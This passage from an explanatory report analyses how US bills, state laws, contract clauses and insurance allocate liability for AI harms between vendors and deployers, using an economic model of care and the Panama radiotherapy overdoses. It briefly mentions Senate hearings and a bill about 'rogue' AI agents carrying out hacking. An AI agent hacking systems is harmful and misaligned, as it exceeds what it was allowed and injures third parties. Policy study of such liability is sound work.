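The section also doesn't mention indemnities. A vendor could argue that an indemnity doesn't limit its liability, because the victim can still recover in full. The deployer could reply that the effect is the same as a limit, and that the bill elsewhere gives deployers a right to reimbursement from vendors.

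### Immunity under the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act on 12 June 2025, and Congress.wiki lists it as S. 2081. The bill's protection applies when a "learned professional" uses an AI product to serve a client. A learned professional has a licence or similar authorisation, owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment. Doctors, lawyers and certified public accountants would normally qualify, but most recruiters and factory managers would not.

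The vendor would have to publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. The first, a model card, describes the training data, test methods and results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The second, a model specification, contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including any hidden text the model receives with a user's request, any constitution used in training and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The vendor could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The vendor would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits.

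The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The vendor would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the product fails. If it missed the deadline and harm resulted, it would lose its immunity for that harm.

The bill relies on existing malpractice law rather than creating a new duty for professionals to check the AI's output. Under that law, a doctor, for instance, is already responsible for careless reliance on a chatbot. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) states that professionals would keep the duty to verify outputs and "stand behind the advice they deliver".

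What would change is that the client could sue only the professional, a result that a vendor cannot achieve through its own contract terms.

### An accountant's mistake

Suppose a woman inherits $800,000 from an aunt abroad. She owes no income tax on the money but must report it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Her accountant uses an AI tool that leaves the necessary form off its checklist. The accountant doesn't notice, and the IRS fines the woman $200,000. The accountant pays $3,000 a year for the tool, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at that amount.

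Under the AI LEAD Act, the client could sue the vendor for her financial loss. She could argue that a reasonable alternative design would have compared the checklist with the IRS's list of forms. She would have more trouble convincing a court that a missing form made the tool "unreasonably dangerous", since courts developed that test mainly for physical injuries.

The accountant used the tool as intended, so the court would have to drop the accountant from the federal case if the vendor could pay. The client could probably still sue the accountant for malpractice in state court, because the bill overrides only state laws that conflict with it. If the accountant compensated the client and then sought reimbursement from the vendor, a court would have to decide whether capping liability at $3,000 for a $200,000 loss was unreasonable.

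Under the RISE Act, a vendor that had met the conditions would owe the client nothing. She would have to sue the accountant, who probably couldn't recover anything from the vendor either, since the immunity covers civil liability generally. She would have a good claim, because a competent tax accountant should know that large foreign inheritances need reporting. But if the mistake was so obscure that a careful accountant would also have missed it, the accountant would not have been negligent, and the client would bear the whole loss.

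The result could also depend on what the vendor knew and when. If it discovered the omission on 1 March and still had not updated its documents in April, it could lose its immunity for a fine caused by the delay. If the harm occurred on 20 March, the vendor would still be protected unless its conduct was reckless.

### Supporters and critics

The sponsors' main argument for the AI LEAD Act is that liability would make companies put safe design before a quick release, according to a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. This argument is strong in the accountant's case because the vendor can correct the checklist once for every customer, while each accountant can check only their own clients' returns.

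At a Senate hearing on hacking by AI agents, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he praised existing common law as flexible enough for new situations, which gives opponents a reason to doubt that a new statute is needed.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg lists several objections to the AI LEAD Act in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (National Law Review, 2025). One is that the Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier, so vendors could be liable for decisions they made under different rules. The objection is fair, but Congress could fix the problem by changing one section.

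The bill's focus on defects that existed at the time of sale would be harder to fix. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot may be safe at launch and become harmful later. Vendors also update models they run on their own computers, and the bill does not specify whether an update counts as a new sale. The European directive deals with this by keeping manufacturers responsible for software they control.

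Other opponents object to AI regulation in general. At the hearing where Ohm spoke, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete with China. They were not discussing the AI LEAD Act specifically, but a bill that exposes vendors to claims over almost any financial loss would probably face the same objection.

The best argument for the RISE Act is that it would give professionals information that most disclaimers leave out. An accountant told that a tool often omits foreign reporting forms knows to check for them, but wouldn't know this from a general warning that answers may be inaccurate. Lummis also argues that vendors face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment.

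According to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that advised Lummis's office during drafting, tentatively endorsed the bill. His reservations were that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much. The bill partly addresses the last concern by requiring companies to justify each redaction, but Kokotajlo wanted them to explain why the redaction served the public interest.

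A more serious problem is that a vendor could disclose a fault instead of fixing it. If it documented that its tool omits the inheritance form, it could keep its immunity even if an engineer could correct the omission in an afternoon. The client would have to prove that the vendor was reckless to leave the fault in place. In the DuPont cases, by contrast, patients could have won by showing that the Teflon was defective, whatever DuPont had told Vitek.

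### What the new Congress may do

Neither bill seems to have left committee, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin and Lummis are retiring from the Senate, so Hawley, who is staying, or other members would have to take the lead in reviving the bills.

Other lawmakers have borrowed from the AI LEAD Act. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes a broad discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes what appears to be the same draft. Under it, vendors would face negligence, warranty and strict liability claims, and courts could not enforce terms that unreasonably limit liability.

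Two proposals from autumn 2026 focus on AI agents. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make both developers and operators liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had said his bill would cover reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, which would be enough for some claims under the AI LEAD Act. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

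Democrats won both houses in November 2026, which improves the prospects of bills that would make vendors liable. But President Trump, who has urged restraint in regulating AI, could veto them, and the parties might compromise by overriding state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with limits on state AI laws. In a June discussion draft, Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte had also proposed overriding some state rules (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). If Congress replaced state liability rules without giving individuals a federal right to sue, injured people could end up worse off. The AI LEAD Act would avoid this by letting states keep stronger protections.

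### Colorado, California and New York

At least one state, Colorado, has already restricted contract terms about AI liability. A law approved on 14 May 2026 makes some indemnities void from 1 January 2027. It covers claims of unlawful discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring, that AI materially influenced. For example, an employer could not agree to cover a vendor's liability for the vendor's own part in a discriminatory decision.

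The rule has an exception for uses that the vendor did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure the system for or agree to by contract. For those uses, a vendor that has met the law's disclosure duties can keep its indemnity, and the law does not make it liable. A vendor that advertises a use therefore cannot rely on a term that excludes it. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* advises vendors to describe intended uses clearly in their documentation. The law's ban on indemnities does not cover physical injuries. The law generally does not affect other terms between businesses, probably including most liability caps.

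California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", an argument similar to the one Air Canada made about its chatbot. The law does not limit what they can write in contracts. As FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or present evidence of someone else's fault. In the inheritance example, the vendor and the accountant could blame each other but not the tool. The vendor could also cite a high-risk-use clause as evidence that it could not foresee how a customer would use its product.

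A New York bill, S7263, would make businesses liable for some harm from chatbots that act as licensed professionals. Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot would not by itself release the business from liability. PPC Land's *New York’s chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor, threatening AI providers* interprets this to mean that warning users the output is not professional advice would not protect the business either, but the bill mentions only a notice that the user is dealing with a chatbot. The bill returned to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and has not become law. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) criticizes the bill as too vague about where lawful information ends and unlicensed advice begins.

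More state laws may follow. Hanson's *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a citizens' group counted 25 states considering liability for companies that fail to protect chatbot users, and three that had already enacted protections. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) identifies a few measures in New York, Virginia and Washington that bar companies from disclaiming liability for specific harms to minors. Other proposals are closer to the RISE Act. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices, while bills in Illinois and New York would apply product liability to AI.

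## What moving liability does to care

A contract, a directive or a Senate bill can change who pays for an accident. Whether it also makes accidents rarer depends on what the paying party can do to prevent them and whether it knows enough to do so. Economists who study law have a standard model that helps predict when a high-risk-use clause should increase care and when it should reduce it.

### Two parties and one accident

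Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the model for an injurer and a victim who are strangers. With small changes, it fits a vendor and a deployer whose product could injure a third person. The vendor spends *x* on care, for instance on testing and redesign. The deployer spends *y*, for instance on checking outputs. The chance of an accident, *p*(*x*, *y*), falls as either of them spends more, and an accident causes a loss *L*. Society does best when the two choose the *x* and *y* that minimise

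*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*L*.

The last term is the expected loss, the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost. The minimum usually leaves some risk, because at some point another dollar of care saves less than a dollar of expected loss.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularised the shortcut of placing the loss on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. Shavell points out that this shortcut assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, so only one needs to act. If each can only reduce the risk, someone has to compare the total cost of every combination of their precautions.

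Dividing the loss between two careless companies can weaken each one's incentive to take care. If each expects to pay half regardless of how careful it was, each will ignore half the benefit of its own care. A negligence rule avoids this in theory, because a company that skips reasonable care while the other is careful pays for the whole loss. But the court then has to determine what reasonable care would have been, which is difficult when the product is an AI model and the evidence is in the vendor's files.

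### A million-dollar accident

Suppose an accident would cost $1,000,000 and has a 4% chance of happening. The vendor could fix a fault for $10,000, which would cut the chance to 1%. The deployer could pay staff $15,000 to review the product's output, which would halve whatever risk remained.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
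| Review only | $15,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Fix only | $10,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Both | $25,000 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $30,000 |

The fix alone is cheapest. Once the vendor has made it, a review would cost $15,000 and save only $5,000. Doing both would be worthwhile if the accident cost more than $3 million.

Now suppose a clause puts the whole loss on a deployer that cannot see the fault or buy the fix. The deployer compares $40,000 with $35,000 and decides to review. The clause has made the deployer take care, but the risk is 2% instead of 1% and the total cost is $15,000 higher than necessary.

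The result is worse if the deployer has only $500,000 to lose. Skipping the review then has an expected cost of 4% of $500,000, or $20,000. Reviewing costs $15,000 plus an expected 2% of $500,000, for a total of $25,000. The deployer skips the review, and the risk stays at 4%. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay a judgment in full. In this example, reviewing makes financial sense only for a deployer with more than $750,000 to lose.

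The vendor's incentive to make the fix depends on how much it expects to pay with the clause in force. The fix lowers the risk by three percentage points, so a vendor with one customer will pay $10,000 for it only if it expects to bear more than about $333,000 of the loss. If the victim could recover the missing $500,000 from the vendor, the vendor would make the fix, even though its contract placed the whole loss on the deployer. A vendor that expected to win such a case, as DuPont usually did, would have less reason to make it.

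A vendor with many customers has more reason to act, because it can often fix software once for all of them. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at $12,000 in fees and the customer bears the rest, the fix would save the vendor at most $360 per customer (3% of $12,000). With 100 similar customers, it would save $36,000 and be worth making, assuming they claim up to the cap. An indemnity from customers who could afford to honour it would remove even this incentive.

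### Coase and the missing bargain

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if people know all the costs and can bargain freely, they will reach the cheapest arrangement no matter whom the law makes liable. The deployer in the example expects to bear $35,000 if it relies on review, but only $10,000 if the vendor makes the fix. It would therefore pay up to $25,000 for a fix that costs the vendor $10,000. If the law made the vendor liable instead, the vendor would make the fix without being asked. The risk is 1% either way, and the clause changes only how money is divided between the two companies.

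Competition can have the same effect without individual negotiations. Shavell shows that if buyers can see how risky each firm's product is, firms take the right amount of care even without liability, because buyers will pay more for safety. But if buyers know only the average risk across the market, a firm that spends money on a fix cannot charge more for its product, so no firm makes the fix.

Buyers may also underestimate the risk. A deployer that believed the chance of an accident was 1% instead of 4% would value the fix at $7,500 and the review at $5,000, so it would pay for neither. It might gladly accept a clause making it responsible for everything.

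Coase stressed that real bargains take time and money, so the law's starting point often determines the outcome. With high-risk products, the person who might get hurt also takes no part in the bargain. A vendor and deployer who negotiate perfectly will minimise only their own joint costs. If they don't expect to pay the victim in full, they can both be better off leaving out a fix that society needs.

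### Whether customers read and bargain

Consumers almost never read the terms. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to 90 software companies' websites. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail software shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part.

Businesses have more at stake and often have lawyers. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *AI Deliverables and Liability* (September 2026) that sophisticated customers increasingly ask AI vendors for accuracy standards, testing and better remedies, but that broad disclaimers remain common for standard AI products. The firm based this on its impression of the market rather than a survey. The Future of Life Institute expected small deployers to lack the power to change AI developers' terms, but it also had no data on negotiations. Klyman notes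 that AI developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely reveal how they enforce their rules.

Large customers may therefore get close to the bargain Coase described, while most others accept the standard terms or go without. Even a customer with bargaining power may not know what to ask for. Delta, for example, had its own agreement with CrowdStrike and still could not test the faulty update.

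### Testing a model from outside

A deployer can test a model's answers without seeing how the model works. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis warning tool that was made by the health software company Epic and already used by hundreds of American hospitals. They compared the tool's alerts with the records of about 38,000 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

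Many hospitals don't do such tests. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of the hospitals they surveyed used predictive models, and that 61% of those hospitals had checked the models' accuracy on their own data. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to do so.

Rare mistakes are especially expensive to find. To be 95% confident that a model misreads fewer than one note in 1,000, a clinic would have to check the model's readings of about 3,000 typical notes against correct ones and find no errors. It might have to repeat the test after an update. The vendor can spread the cost of such a test over all its customers and collect their reports of errors. Nuclear operators manage such checks through commercial-grade dedication, but they have specialist staff.

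### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

The example assumed that a review halves the risk. Recent experiments give reasons to doubt that people will do so well with AI.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The study was small, and a doctor with a real patient could order tests or ask a colleague, but few deployers train their reviewers for 20 hours.

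Liability is supposed to give people a reason to check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Access to an AI assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. In a further experiment, the researchers added an incentive similar to liability by paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done. People did better overall, but a faulty assistant still made them less accurate. A lawsuit would put more at stake than these small payments, but its consequences would also be much less immediate.

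Warnings have a similar weakness. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic questions and on estimating quantities in images. The researchers tried three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer. All three made people rely less on bad advice but generally did not make them better at choosing when to rely on the model. A general warning may also lead people to reject more good advice.

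More specific help seems to work better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when the answers came with sources. The vendor usually decides whether a product shows sources, so its spending on design can make the deployer's review more effective.

If a review removed only a quarter of the risk in the example, the deployer would spend $15,000 to save $10,000. Its total would be $45,000, compared with $40,000 if it did nothing. If the deployer knew this, it would stop reviewing, and the risk would remain at 4% despite the clause. Otherwise, it would keep paying for a check that gave it false confidence.

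### Insurers' exclusions

Insurance can make up for a deployer's lack of assets. An insurer that can see how careful deployers are can also charge the careful ones less. An insurer with many customers might notice that one vendor's model causes most of its claims, and refuse to cover anyone who uses that model until the vendor fixes the fault.

Some insurers have instead begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. One version removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. It excludes claims over any use of AI. It is unclear how many policies now contain such terms. Other insurers sell cover specifically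 for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI that performs worse than expected.

An insurance exclusion may encourage care by a deployer that could pay the whole loss itself, since the deployer can no longer pass the cost of its mistakes to an insurer. If the deployer has only $500,000, the exclusion mainly harms the victim, who loses the best source of compensation.

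Such a deployer might not buy cover even if an insurer offered it. A fair premium plus the cost of review would come to $35,000, but going without both costs the deployer only $20,000. As Shavell explains, part of the premium would pay for losses that the deployer would otherwise escape. A legal duty to insure could solve this problem if insurers were willing to sell the cover.

### The Panama overdoses

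An accident at Panama's National Cancer Institute shows what can happen when a vendor makes the deployer responsible for checking and the deployer doesn't check. The institute treated cancer with gamma rays from a cobalt machine. Staff placed metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue, and planning software from Multidata, a small company in St. Louis, calculated how long each treatment should last. For some calculations, the software accepted no more than four blocks.

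The main account is *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), by experts whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sent at the government's request. When a doctor wanted five blocks, the physicists at first left the smallest out of the calculation, knowing this made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000, they found they could enter several blocks as one shape by tracing the inner edges in one loop and the outer edges in another.

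If the loops ran in opposite directions, the treatment time was essentially correct. If they ran in the same direction, it was about twice as long as it should have been. The software displayed the same diagram of the blocks as it did for a correct entry and gave no warning.

The hospital used the new method for 28 patients before it discovered the error in March 2001. According to an early FDA statement, their overdoses ranged from 20% to 100%. Eight patients had died by the time the IAEA's experts arrived that May, and the experts thought radiation had probably caused at least five of the deaths. They expected about three-quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications.

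#### The check that nobody made

Two physicists checked that they had copied the computer's figures correctly into each patient's chart, but nobody checked whether the figures were right. A hand calculation, or a test with the beam aimed at a tank of water, would have revealed the error. When doctors noticed in November that patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea, the physicists reviewed the charts and found nothing wrong, because they still assumed the computer was right.

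The disclaimer in Multidata's manual, which the IAEA quotes, made users responsible for this check by telling them to verify results "through independent means" before relying on them. However, the manual didn't explain how to trace the outline of a block or specifically warn against other methods. The disclaimer gave the physicists a general reason for caution, but it didn't identify the shortcut as dangerous.

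The hospital also had little capacity for extra work. McCormick (2004), in *Can Software Kill?*, reports that two of its five physicists had left and the others sometimes worked 16-hour days. Staff had warned in 1997 that human error could lead to overdoses unless conditions improved. Even so, the hospital's managers could have required a hand calculation for each new plan, which would have been a modest precaution given the danger.

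Outside auditors did not find the fault either. In February 2001, while the overdoses were still happening, they tested the software on several arrangements, including one with a single block. The measured doses were within about 2% of the prescribed ones. Nobody had told the auditors about the new way of entering blocks, so they did not try it.

#### What Multidata knew

Mick Conley, Multidata's general business manager, told McCormick that the company had done nothing wrong. He said the software had calculated the correct dose for the data it received, and that the hospital should have noticed the unexpected result. He added that the physicists had never asked for help and that the hospital had no service contract.

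Two letters from Multidata to its customers, reproduced in NRC (2001), show how its explanation changed. In June 2001, it stressed the limit on the number of blocks and urged customers to follow the manual. In August, it conceded that the software accepted improper entries and identified the real problem as an outline that crossed itself, not too many blocks. The IAEA's experts had produced the same fault with one small block, so a customer who stayed within the limit could have made the same mistake.

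By then, Multidata was testing a fix it could offer to every customer, a program that automatically rejected such outlines. FDA inspectors found that Multidata had received at least six complaints about calculation errors involving blocks and had known of the failure since at least September 1992, before the hospital installed the software in 1993. If the inspectors were right, the company waited almost nine years to make a change it had ready for testing within months of learning about the accident. The change may have been easier to make in 2001, because outside investigators had already traced the cause.

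The FDA listed both the hospital's failure to verify its plans and the software's handling of the blocks as contributing factors. Verifying the plans and fixing the software were probably both worth doing. In the worked example, taking both precautions makes sense for any loss above $3 million, and a malpractice lawyer told McCormick that each of the 28 patients might be entitled to $500,000 to $1 million, or $14 million to $28 million in total. Multidata had annual sales of about $2 million, so it may have been as judgment-proof as the deployer in the example.

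#### Who bore the consequences

Panamanian prosecutors charged three of the hospital's physicists with second-degree murder. A court convicted two of them of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to four years in prison, Baseline reports. The court acquitted the third. Conley said the ruling "does not surprise me".

The two physicists fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than McGee did, because they were punished for a result that came partly from a fault they did not know about. They could have checked the result, but the threat of prison is unlikely to make someone check a method they believe makes treatment safer.

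Attempts to sue Multidata in the United States had failed by March 2004, but the FDA had obtained a consent decree against the company in May 2003. The decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, stopped Multidata from making or selling radiotherapy devices for the American market until it improved its methods. MD+DI reports that the agency cited both the Panama overdoses and manufacturing problems going back many years. Inspectors had found similar faults in the company's software testing in 1993, 1995 and 1998, and Multidata never answered the warning letter that followed the 1998 inspection.

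The problem continued after the decree. According to 24x7 (2016), the FDA warned users in 2016 to stop using Multidata's devices after learning that the company had sold at least two in the United States without the required notification.

### The case for the clauses

The worked example favours placing the loss on the vendor because the vendor's fix is cheap. Suppose the fix would cost $60,000 because the vendor would have to learn how one particular hospital works. The review alone would then be the cheapest precaution, at a total of $35,000, and a clause that placed the loss on a hospital able to pay would lead to that result. Deployers often know more than vendors about the setting, such as which patients they treat, who will read the output and what other safeguards exist.

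A clause can also discourage a use that is not worth its risks. If the tool would save the hospital only $30,000 but expose it to $35,000 in review costs and expected losses, the hospital would not use it. That is the right decision if no cheaper fix exists, but if the $10,000 fix exists and the hospital cannot get it, the clause deters a worthwhile use.

Vendors also argue that open-ended liability is out of proportion to their fees. Morgan Lewis warns that a vendor liable for every later consequence would become an insurer of decisions it cannot control. Suppose 1,000 companies use a general model, and ten of them use it in ways that carry an expected loss of $40,000 each. If the vendor had to cover those losses and could not tell the customers apart, it would need to charge each customer another $400. With a clause disclaiming liability for high-risk uses, a company that uses the model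 to draft emails does not subsidise one that uses it to calculate drug doses. The vendor could also sell a separate, more expensive version for dangerous uses, as some makers of operating systems do for aircraft.

If suppliers cannot separate these risks, they may leave the market, as Galasso and Luo found with implant materials. The people who lose access may be those with the fewest alternatives. Panama's cancer institute chose Multidata because it could not afford the software that usually came with its radiation machine, according to a letter from the distributor. The head of its radiotherapy unit told McCormick that some patients died waiting for treatment during the investigation of the overdoses, though she did not know how many. If Multidata had refused to sell to the institute, these 28 patients might have avoided injury, but others might have gone untreated.

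These arguments support giving deployers some responsibility but do not require a blanket disclaimer. Morgan Lewis recommends that the contract define the intended use, list the safeguards each side must provide and assign losses according to who controlled the conduct that caused them. Such a contract might have required Multidata to report known calculation errors and the hospital to check every treatment time by hand, though the hospital would still have needed enough physicists to do the checks.
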